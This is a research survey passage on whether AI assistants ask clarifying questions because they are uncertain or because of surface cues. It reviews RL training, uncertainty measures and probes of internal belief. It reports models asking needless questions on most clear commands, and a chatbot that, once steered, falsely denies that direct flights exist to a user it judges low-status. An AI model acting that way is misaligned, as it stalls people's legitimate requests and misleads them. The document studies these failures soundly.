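A reward that depends only on the result avoids the problem with labels. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built one from detailed descriptions of photographs. They removed between 1 and 15 details from each description and had a language model turn the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant, a model with 8 billion parameters, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own. If k details were missing, the reward was

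(number of missing details in the assistant's description) / k.

During training, the assistant had to ask exactly k questions. A *patient* user answered every question. An *impatient* user stopped answering at a random point, with a probability of (b/k)^1.5 of answering no more than b questions. With ten missing details (k = 10), for instance, the impatient user had a 35% chance of answering five questions or fewer.

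Training greatly improved the assistants' questions. When patient users answered k questions, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the missing details, compared with 78.2% for the one trained with patient users and 76.4% for the one trained with impatient users. When the assistants could not ask questions, they recovered only 14.8%, 13.6% and 18.2%, respectively. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the conversations, not from better guessing.

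A cue rule could earn part of this reward. Many photographs have a background, a light source and objects in certain positions, so a standard list of questions about such things would recover some details from almost any image. But the list would waste some of the k available questions on details already in the request, and each wasted question could mean one fewer detail recovered. The assistant therefore has a reason to read the request before choosing a question. Pranav M R and colleagues did not compare their assistants with a fixed list, so it is unknown how much reading the request would increase the reward.

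The trained assistants also wrote questions that were 22 to 37 words longer on average, and they received longer answers, so some of the improvement may come from fitting more into each exchange. In the tests where the assistants could choose when to stop, the trained ones still did 6 to 17 percentage points better than the untrained one after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the texts. One of the four differences was not statistically significant.

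Those tests gave the assistants up to 2k questions and let them decide before each one whether to continue. Both trained assistants stopped too early. With patient users, the assistant trained with patient users got 1.9 fewer answers on average than when it had to ask k questions, and the one trained with impatient users got 4.8 fewer. Average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the combination of assistant and user.

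The assistants had no reason to stop early, because the reward did not penalize questions and another one could only help or leave the result unchanged. But training fixed the number of questions in advance, so they learned which questions to ask without ever practicing deciding when to stop. An assistant that practices both could still learn only which questions to ask, if a cue such as the length of the conversation predicts well enough when to stop.

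Pranav M R and colleagues expected that training an assistant with impatient users might teach it to ask its most valuable questions first, but this training showed no clear advantage. When impatient users answered up to k questions, the assistant trained with such users recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

The researchers then tested the assistant trained with patient users on 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions. The assistant never stopped asking on its own, so each person decided when to stop. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one. They also spent less time and got images closer to the original. An assistant that has learned what to ask but not when to stop can be very helpful to users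 who can judge when they have said enough, but a user who does not realize that "San José" is ambiguous cannot judge this.

### Listing interpretations instead of asking

Saparina and Lapata (2025) provide the best evidence in this section that reward can teach more than familiar cues, though their method, IntentRL, doesn't involve asking questions. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to list the possible meanings of a request, each with its own answer, and let the user choose. In one example, a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model should write two database queries.

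The training data contain one or more valid answers to each request. For an ambiguous request, which has several, the model earns

(number of valid answers it finds) / (number of valid answers).

For a clear request, which has only one correct answer, the model earns 1 divided by the number of answers it lists, if one of them is correct. In the film example, listing one correct query earns 0.5 and listing both earns 1. Adding a wrong third query does not reduce the reward in that example, but adding a wrong second answer to a clear request halves it.

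The number of valid answers therefore acts as an ambiguity label, as in CIGAsk. The model could still use a superficial cue to decide when to list several answers. But to earn the reward, it must also find the different meanings and write a correct query for each, which is harder to do without understanding the request.

The reward also penalizes long lists only lightly. Training used three ambiguous requests for every clear one. A model that always listed five answers, including every valid one, would earn 1 on the ambiguous requests and 0.2 on the clear ones, for an average of 0.8. Leaving out the needless answers could raise that average by at most 0.2.

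Saparina and Lapata trained the model on Ambrosia, a collection of requests to artificial databases, then tested it on AmbiQT, which uses real databases with more complicated structures. They compared it with the same model before training, and with a version that had learned by imitation from example interpretations and answers. The figures show how often each one found every valid answer to an ambiguous request:

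| Model | New requests from Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Imitation | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| IntentRL | 74.1% | 49.1% |

Imitation greatly improved performance on requests like those in training, but not on AmbiQT's unfamiliar databases, where the model trained on reward kept much of its advantage. If that model had learned only cues peculiar to Ambrosia's databases, it should have done about as badly on AmbiQT as the model trained by imitation. Its list of meanings also resembles a simple belief, since it shows which goals remain possible, though not how likely each one is.

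However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. IntentRL wrote out its reasoning before answering, but the imitator did not, because the dataset had no examples of reasoning to copy. Writing out the possibilities may have helped as much as the reward did. The two datasets also share some types of ambiguity, such as a request that could refer to either of two similar columns. A much larger model with 235 billion parameters and no special training found every valid answer in 38.2% of the AmbiQT cases, so general ability accounts for some of the skill.

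The AmbiQT test also covers only ambiguous requests, so it does not show whether the model can recognize a clear request in an unfamiliar database. Saparina and Lapata trained another version of the model for a separate set of questions about short passages. When these questions were clear, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were right, almost the same as before training. It included the right answer 91% of the time, but usually added alternatives that the user did not need.

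## Whether existing models' questions follow their uncertainty

Researchers can also compare an existing model's questions with its uncertainty. The chat models in these tests learned mainly from human preferences and from rewards for completing tasks, so their behavior shows the effects of that training, not those of an assistance reward.

### Measuring doubt about what the user means

To measure a model's uncertainty without examining its internals, experimenters usually look at the spread of its answers. They give the model the same request several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. For a request about San José, the entropy is 0 if all ten answers concern the city in California, and 1 bit if five concern that city and five concern the one in Costa Rica.

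Answers can also vary because the model lacks a fact. A model asked for the population of San José, California, might give five different numbers without any doubt about which city the user means, and a question to the user would not help. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to isolate doubt about intent with a method called INTENT-SIM. The model writes a clarifying question, then generates ten answers to it in the user's role. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy across the groups is the measure of doubt about intent. For the request "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated answers, 80% were awards won and 20% were nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. This figure does not depend on whether the model knows the number of awards. But the method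 can miss an ambiguity that the model's question does not address. If the question to a traveler is about dates, the simulated answers do not measure doubt about which San José she means.

Zhang and Choi tested whether INTENT-SIM could identify the requests where clarification would improve the answer. The score was the probability of ranking a request that benefits from clarification above one that does not, so 0.5 is chance. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of model and task, and was the best of four methods in four of them. Another method showed the model some examples and then asked it, "Is a follow-up question needed here?" This method scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so these models, GPT-3 and Llama 2, could hardly tell when a question would help. Zhang and Choi did not study when the models ask questions without being prompted to.

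A narrow spread can also come from ignorance. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has only learned about the later film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time. Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question allows, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a given model can produce. On average, even the strongest model they tested could produce far fewer correct answers than the question allowed. If a model doesn't ask for clarification because it has not learned about the second San José, it fails to help the user, but this does not show that it ignores its own uncertainty.

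### People are an inconsistent guide

Models learn partly from human conversation, so it matters whether people ask questions when they lack information. Testoni and Fernández (2024) studied this in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, using CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another draws it. They measured how uncertain a small drawing model, trained on recorded games, was about which pictures to add and about their size, position and orientation. This uncertainty barely predicted when human players asked a question, with an average precision of 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random guessing.

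Much of the mismatch may come from the human players. They asked about size after only about 6% of the 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned a picture without giving its size. About 23% of these instructions led to a question, and 27% of those questions were about size. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports a similar result from a building game, in which people almost never asked about ambiguous references, while language models sometimes did.

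Testoni and Fernández then added a fixed rule to the drawing model, which made it ask about a picture's size whenever its entropy over small, medium and large passed a threshold. The model drew 76.9% of the pictures in the right size without questions, and 77.3% when it asked at the same points as the human players. With a separate network trained to imitate the timing of human questions, it reached 80.1%, asking an average of 1.5 questions per game. With the entropy rule, it reached 82.4% with about one question per game and 87.3% with about 3.5. The model's uncertainty was therefore a useful guide to when it needed help, and a better one than the timing of human questions. But the researchers wrote the rule, so the experiment does not show that a model would adopt it on its own.

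### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

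The evidence that the models knew about the ambiguity and didn't mention it is weaker than the title suggests. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have recognized all 575 ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer also discouraged the models from asking for clarification. A user who gets the wrong answer to a trivia question can ask again, so the best policy under an assistance reward might seldom ask for clarification either.

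Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, which would be the kind of cue that concerns us here. A more favorable explanation is that the passages all concerned one meaning, and the models reasonably inferred that most users have that meaning in mind. The study did not measure how much the passages changed the models' beliefs about intent, so it does not show which explanation is right.

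*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) compares models' requests for clarification with a separate measure of their uncertainty. A model saw three grids of colored squares and a person's description of one, such as "Bottom left is bright pink." The researchers first had the model choose a grid five times and used the share of choices that agreed with the majority as its confidence. They then repeated the task, telling the model to ask for clarification when uncertain.

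GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the harder ones. In the rounds where it asked, its choices before asking were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% overall, so it tended to ask when it needed help. Its confidence in those rounds was still 96%, against 99% overall. Confidence was measured by agreement among five samples, which nearly always agreed, so it varied too little for a useful comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, asked in about a quarter of the rounds at every level of difficulty. The researchers judged only 42% of its questions relevant to the task, and its accuracy in the rounds where it asked fell slightly, from 78% to 74%, after a person answered.

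### Vague wording and look-alike pieces

The most informative test so far changes the source of the ambiguity. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recorded games in which a person who could see a target pattern told an AI system which of 24 puzzle pieces to place. They replayed single turns to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They used a separate prompt to get each model's probability for every piece, and computed the entropy of those probabilities in nats. Equal probabilities on two pieces give 0.69 nats, and equal probabilities on all 24 give 3.18.

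The stated beliefs were informative. GPT-4.1 gave an average probability of 55% to the piece it placed, and it was right 53% of the time. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer averaged 97%, far above its accuracy.

In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the person's instruction at four levels, from overly specific to vague. In another, they kept the instruction the same and varied how much the other pieces looked like the target, from clearly different to similar. The table gives the average change for each step toward more ambiguity.

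| Change | Accuracy | Entropy of the stated belief | Share of turns on which the model placed a piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer instruction, GPT-4.1 | −21 points | +0.31 nats | −9 points |
| Vaguer instruction, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Fell | About +0.5 nats | About −24 points |
| More look-alike pieces, all three models | −12 to −25 points | +0.05 to +0.19 nats | Almost no change |

The models held back when instructions were vague but hardly did so when there were look-alike pieces, although the two caused about the same number of mistakes. They may have followed a rule such as "wait if the description is short on detail", or they may have deferred according to a wrong belief, since their stated beliefs show the same pattern. When look-alikes appeared, the models seldom divided their probability among them. On 38% of turns with images, the most probable piece changed, usually to a look-alike,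 and the model was almost as sure of the new piece as it had been of the old one. Training the models to act on their uncertainty better would not fix this, because their stated beliefs contain too little uncertainty.

A model can also hold back without asking a question. GPT-5 asked a clarifying question on 16.7% of turns with images, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the AI system in the original game had placed the wrong piece (22.3%) as on turns where it had placed the right one (11.1%). That difference nearly disappeared when GPT-5 received text descriptions of the pieces instead of images. All three models held back more when the entropy of their stated belief was higher, but that entropy predicted their mistakes poorly, scoring 0.55 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

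A study with 210 people shows the harm of using a poor guide to decide when to express doubt. Participants read a message describing the piece that the system had placed and decided whether to accept it. They accepted 79% of the correct placements and 57% of the wrong ones. Adding an expression of doubt whenever GPT-4.1's entropy was high reduced these figures to 60% and 50%, so acceptance fell more for correct placements than for wrong ones. When the researchers added doubt only to placements they knew to be wrong, participants accepted 74% of the correct ones and 36% of the wrong ones.

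### Changing the wording alone

Poelitz and colleagues changed the ambiguity while keeping the wording fixed. No published study seems to have done the reverse with a current model, changing the wording while keeping the ambiguity fixed and recording how often the model asks a question. The nearest evidence concerns models' judgments. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, phrasing each question in nine ways without changing its content. The model's judgment depended on the phrasing in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. A model's decision to ask a question probably depends on phrasing too.

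The puzzle could provide the missing test. An experimenter would write each instruction in two tones, "the pink spiral piece" and "um, maybe the pink spiral piece, I guess", and try both on a board with one pink spiral and on a board with two. The model should also learn that the person is reading from a card that is always right, because otherwise her hesitation might suggest that she has described the wrong piece. A model whose questions follow its uncertainty would ask whenever the board has two pink spirals, regardless of tone, while a cue-driven model would ask whenever the instruction sounds hesitant, even if only one piece fits.

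The experimenter should elicit the model's belief in all four conditions, because the hesitant tone might lead the model to ask by spreading its belief over more pieces. The test would also need many instructions, since current models ask so rarely. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the asking rate from 5% to 10% would require about 430 instructions in each condition.

### CLAIM and the use of disagreement

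Some researchers measure uncertainty explicitly and train a model on the result. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has five different language models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. It marks the request as needing clarification if the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45. One differing answer out of five gives an entropy of 0.50 in nats, or 0.72 in bits, so this rule marks every request unless all five answers agree. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model settles any conflict between the two verdicts.

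For requests that need clarification, the program writes three candidate questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. Yang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples made this way.

On one benchmark, the trained model decided correctly whether to ask 81.9% of the time, while seven models without this training scored between 54% and 78%. On CLAMBER, a broader benchmark, it scored 65.2%, while the others scored between 53% and 62%. These scores measure how often the models' decisions match labels, not how well their questions match their own uncertainty, but they suggest that general training does not reliably teach a model when to ask. Yang and colleagues built CLAIM partly for this reason and partly to avoid the cost of human labels.

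Disagreement alone was a poor training signal. A version trained only on the entropy verdicts scored 48.6% on CLAMBER, below all seven untrained models. Five models can disagree because some have a fact wrong, or because a request, such as one for gift ideas, has many good answers.

When someone uses the finished CLAIM model, it reads the request once and either asks or answers, without measuring entropy. It learned in training which requests made five other models disagree, but it could have done so from superficial cues, as with the ambiguity labels in CIGAsk. Its gaps in knowledge may also differ from those of the five models.

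### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 500,000 sessions from everyday use of Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

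A rise in questions with difficulty is what uncertainty-driven deference predicts, but there are several other explanations:

- Complex tasks involve more decisions. An agent with a fixed 2% chance of asking at each decision would ask at least once in 10% of tasks with five decisions and in 22% of tasks with twelve.
- Many stops have little to do with what the user wants. Claude stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases. In 21% it wanted test results or other diagnostic information, and in 12% it needed a password or some other form of access. The largest group, 35%, offered the user a choice between approaches, which may or may not reflect doubt about her goal.
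- The product itself can prompt questions. Anthropic mentions Plan Mode, a feature of Claude Code, as a possible influence.
- Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Claude could have learned that long or complicated requests call for a question, whether or not anything is unclear.
- People may bring different kinds of work to the agent as they gain experience, and may describe complex tasks less completely.

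Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, so the categories depend on a model's reading of each session. Anthropic did not measure Claude's uncertainty before each question. A more direct check would compare tasks of the same length and complexity that differ only in whether the request omits important information. Anthropic could also check how often the user's reply changed what Claude did next.

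## Looking for beliefs about a human's goal inside the network

Questioning a model and sampling its answers show its uncertainty only through its outputs. Researchers with access to a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers pass to one another, can also look for a belief there. They usually train a *probe*, a small model that estimates some quantity from the activations.

### Reading a belief and changing it

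The booking game with two San Josés is simple enough to show the whole method, because the experimenter can calculate the correct belief after any message.

1. She runs the trained program on many histories. For each one, she records the activations a and calculates b, the probability that Bayes' rule gives to Costa Rica.
2. She fits a linear probe, b ≈ w · a + c, to some of the histories and measures its error on the rest. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations.
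3. She fits the same kind of probe to an untrained network's activations and to the raw input, such as a count of the words in each message.
4. She changes the trained program's activations along the probe's direction, lets the program continue, and records whether it asks a question.

If u is w scaled to length 1 and t is the value she wants along that direction, the change in the last step is

a′ = a + (t − u · a) u.

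Everything at right angles to u stays as it was. Each step excludes one explanation and leaves another:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the belief in new histories | The probe memorized its examples | Any network, or the words alone, would allow the same reading |
| It reads the belief better than probes on an untrained network or the raw input | Training added nothing | The program computes the belief but decides whether to ask in some other way |
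| Changing the activations changes whether the program asks, and a random change of the same size does not | The direction has no effect on asking | The direction also carries something else, such as tone |

The probe has to be simple, because a large one could compute the belief from a copy of the message. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) recommends simple functions to avoid such trivial results. The edit in the last step also has to be selective. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires this because an edit that damages the rest of the network's state can change behavior for reasons unrelated to the belief. In the booking game, an edit to the belief about the city should not change the travel date.

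A network can contain a belief that a probe can read without using that belief to decide when to ask the human a question. Suppose one activation, x₁, is 1 for ambiguous requests and 0 for clear ones, while another, x₂, is 1 for a hesitant tone and 0 for a firm one. The network uses x₁ to word its questions, but it asks them whenever x₂ is above 0.5. A probe on x₁ detects ambiguity perfectly, yet changing x₁ never changes whether the network asks.

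The opposite error, concluding that the belief drives the questions when the tone does, is harder to notice. If tone and ambiguity always go together in the histories used for fitting, the probe ½x₁ + ½x₂ also predicts ambiguity perfectly, and the usual penalty on large weights favors it over x₁ alone. Raising the probe's output from 0 to 1 raises both activations, so the program starts to ask questions, and the experimenter would wrongly credit the belief. To avoid this, she has to fit the probe to histories in which tone and ambiguity vary independently.

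### Networks whose correct belief is known

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions, both in how they behave and in what they keep in memory. For a pair of levers that each either pay or don't, the exact solution needs to store only how often each lever has paid and failed to pay. The researchers trained a small network to translate an agent's memory into the contents of the Bayesian solution's memory, then computed the output the Bayesian solution would produce from it. This output closely matched the agent's across ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks.

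This result is less impressive for the bandits, where the translation was often about as accurate on untrained networks as on trained ones. The researchers suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network sends every history to a different internal state and so keeps a scrambled record of all its inputs. A flexible enough translator can recover the counts from that record even though the network has not learned to count.

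The researchers also translated in the other direction, placing the Bayesian summary into the network's memory and computing the network's output from it. This resembles an intervention, and it worked less well because the outputs sometimes differed noticeably from the Bayesian ones. A likely reason is that trained networks tend to keep surplus detail, as Ortega and colleagues noted. For example, a network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, even though a Bayesian would hold the same belief after both. Overwriting such a network's belief may therefore erase other information that it uses.

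Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is closer to the case of an assistant. In one task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it. The researchers measured the *mutual information* between the network's memory and the correct belief, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits.

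In a corridor of length 50, a network could hold at most 6.67 bits of information about the correct belief, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network below 5 bits earned the highest possible reward. This version of the task involves no real uncertainty, though, because an agent that remembers everything always knows where it is and where the treasure is. The 6.67 bits correspond to 102 equally common situations (51 positions, each with two possible treasure locations), so only one bit concerns the treasure. In a version with uncertainty, where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, networks with more information about the correct belief still tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55).

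A further experiment included quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the agent's memory held less and less information about these quantities and more about the ones that mattered, even long after the agent's behavior had become optimal. A booking program that can tell from the user's tone when to ask a question might likewise lose its estimate of how uncertain the user's goal is.

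Mutual information detects any statistical dependence, however complicated, so a high value does not show that the rest of the network can use the information. It also fell when Lambrechts and colleagues made the agents act more randomly, which produced less familiar histories. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that even Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", and proposes ways to train agents that respond to their own lack of knowledge.

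The clearest picture of a belief inside a network comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for moving between each pair of states while emitting symbol x, an observer with belief η updates it to

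η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For the process the researchers chose, the correct beliefs form an intricate fractal. A linear probe on the transformer's 64 final activations reproduced it.

Three checks support this result. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the center of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals when inputs and beliefs are unrelated.

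Another of their processes has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. A network could merge those beliefs without making its next prediction worse, but the transformer kept them apart. Distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief was readable only from all the layers together, so a probe on any single layer would have missed it. An equivalent check for the booking program would compare its internal states at beliefs of 50% and 70% in Costa Rica. The program should ask in both cases, so its behavior does not show whether it distinguishes them.

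Shai and colleagues say that they did not test whether the transformer updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and their probes do not show that it uses the belief. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes an intervention that tests for such use in networks of this kind. The test moves a network's belief through the triangle toward a target in 20 small steps, then compares the network's next prediction with the one that the target belief implies, for 496 targets. According to the paper's full title, unregularized probes, which have no penalty on large weights, favor features that are unfaithful under intervention. But adding a penalty does not fully solve the problem, since it favored the misleading probe in the example with x₁ and x₂.

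These networks had to track hidden states, coins, levers and their own positions. The results make it plausible that an assistant would form a belief about a human's goal if its reward depended on that goal, but none of these networks had to track what a person wanted.

### What a person believes and what a person wants

Probes for "beliefs" in language models can refer to quite different things. Consider a story that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, use as an example. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. A model that reads this story might represent:

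- a fact, that the pitcher now contains almond milk;
- Noor's belief, that it still contains oat milk;
- a spread of probability over what somebody wants, such as a 70% chance that the customer would like oat milk and a 30% chance that she would like almond.

An assistance game requires a probability distribution over what the human might want, because that distribution determines whether a question is worth asking. The story explicitly includes the customer's request for oat milk, so it leaves no uncertainty about what the customer wants.

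Zhu and colleagues gave the language model Mistral-7B a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained probes on the activations of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether the main character, such as Noor, believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted this with more than 80% accuracy.

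The researchers then shifted the activations along different directions while the model answered questions about what the character believed. They used random directions, the direction for "the character believes this", and a joint direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows the share of correct answers for stories where the character saw the change, stories where she missed it, and matched pairs of the two.

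| Model and change | Character saw it | Character missed it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no change | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, character's belief | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, joint direction | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no change | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint direction | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

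The direction for the character's belief did nothing useful, even though a probe could read that belief. The joint direction greatly improved Mistral's answers, and a version found on one type of question also helped somewhat on others. When Zhu and colleagues used the joint direction on DeepSeek, however, it mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The share of pairs with both answers correct hardly changed, and a random direction did slightly better. The joint direction may just make DeepSeek more likely to give the answer that contradicts the facts, whether or not the character missed the change.

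Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a chatbot's model of its user. They generated conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and trained two sets of probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations. The *reading* probes used activations after an added sentence, "I think the age of this user is" (or one of the other attributes). The *control* probes used those at the end of the user's last message.

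To test the probes, the researchers shifted the activations toward opposite values, such as high and low status, and had GPT-4 judge which of the two resulting replies matched which value. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Probe | Accuracy in reading the attribute | Success in changing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 94–98% | 80–93% |
| Control | 91–96% | 93–100% |

For all four attributes, the probes that read the attribute best were therefore worse at changing the replies. This may be because the added sentence prompts the chatbot to work out the user's age, whereas a normal reply may use age in a different form or not at all. To learn what drives an assistant's questions, an experimenter should record activations when the assistant is deciding whether to ask.

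In a study with 19 people, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. When a probe was wrong about a person, it could still correctly show what the chatbot had inferred. For example, the dashboard classified one man as female when the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. A probe for an assistant's belief should likewise reveal the belief the assistant acts on, even if that belief is wrong.

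A user's age or income is evidence about what she wants, but representing it is not the same as having a belief about her wants. A chatbot handled this difference badly in one of Chen and colleagues' examples. Asked about travel to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers changed its internal estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A sensible booking program might assign a higher probability to such a user wanting a cheap ticket, but it would still report the same flights as available.

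*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies a language model's own goals rather than its beliefs about a human's goal. It transfers internal states from one run of the model to another and checks whether the model switches to a different sub-goal. A booking program could have "search for flights" as its current sub-goal without any estimate of where the user wants to go.

### Readable ambiguity that does not control asking

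Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, come closest to testing inside the network whether deference is driven by uncertainty or by cues. They gave language models short commands, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. The model could act on an item or ask a question. Every command appeared twice, word for word, once with a list that made it clear and once with a list that made it ambiguous, so wording could not explain any difference between the two cases.

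The researchers needed models that asked about some clear commands but not others, and five qualified. Four of them asked needless questions about 84–90% of clear commands, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for 36%. The researchers fitted two probes at the last position before each reply, one for whether the command was ambiguous and one for whether the model was about to ask.

In the four models that nearly always asked, the ambiguity probe gave almost the same reading whether the model then asked or acted. Negative scores mean "clear", and for Qwen2.5-3B, clear commands averaged −2.22 when the model asked a question and −2.65 when it acted. The models' activations therefore contained the information that the question was unnecessary.

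The two directions differed more sharply when the researchers intervened on them. A strong push along the direction for asking turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. A push toward "clear" along the ambiguity direction stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in gemma-2-2b. When the researchers pushed toward "ambiguous" in cases where these two models had acted correctly, the models asked in 0 of 13 cases and 1 of 12. The researchers report pushing both ways along the ambiguity direction for only these two models, and the last two samples are small enough that the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%.

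Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the belief has no causal role in the decision. Their result is strong evidence that changing this direction does not affect the decision, but the belief could still have a causal role. The decision may depend on ambiguity in a form that the probe did not find, as the difference between Chen and colleagues' two sets of probes suggests. Zavattari and colleagues also changed the activations only at the last position, so later layers could still recompute from the list of items at earlier positions that the command was clear.

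The direction for asking is not fully understood either. For comparison, the researchers found a "style" direction by telling the models to always ask or never ask. Pushing gemma-2-2b along this direction stopped all 76 needless questions, while a stronger push along the asking probe's direction stopped 9. The questions in that model may come largely from a habit of replying in a certain style.

Phi-4, by contrast, tended to ask when its activations indicated more doubt. Among clear commands, its average ambiguity score was −12 when it asked a question and −41 when it acted. Uncertainty-driven deference predicts this pattern, but this is a correlation in one model, and something else about those commands could have affected both the score and the decision.

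The researchers combined the two probes in a rule added to Qwen2.5-3B, which suppressed a question whenever one probe indicated a clear command and the other indicated that the model was about to ask. In three sets of 200 new tasks, mistakes fell from 86–95 to 16–24, and the model lost only two to four of its roughly 93 justified questions. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions did not help. But the researchers' rule supplied the connection between the ambiguity reading and the decision to ask.

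Other recent work finds similar gaps between what researchers can read in a network and what they can control. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) predicted from an agent's activations how firmly it was committed to its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. Pushing the activations toward a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size.

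Steering can have clearer effects on what a model writes about ambiguity. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the current Dalai Lama's birth year and told to mention any ambiguity. The model normally answered that there was none, but with an "ambiguity" direction added, it called the wording slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. Commenting on ambiguity when told to is easier than deciding to ask, though. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) does steer behavior, but it counts clarifying questions and refusals as the same kind of response, even though a program that refuses to book has not learned when to ask.

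None of these language models was trained on an assistance reward. A network could also detect that a command is ambiguous without representing a belief about the user's goal, such as which draft the user probably means.

### Testing an assistant trained on reward alone

The most direct experiment would train a network on the shared reward of a small assistance game and then, in distinguishing cases, intervene on its belief about the human's goal. Unlike AssistanceZero, the network should have no separate output trained to predict the goal, so that any belief it forms must come from the reward. The booking game would work if it had a few more cities and some evidence besides the message, such as the user's calendar.

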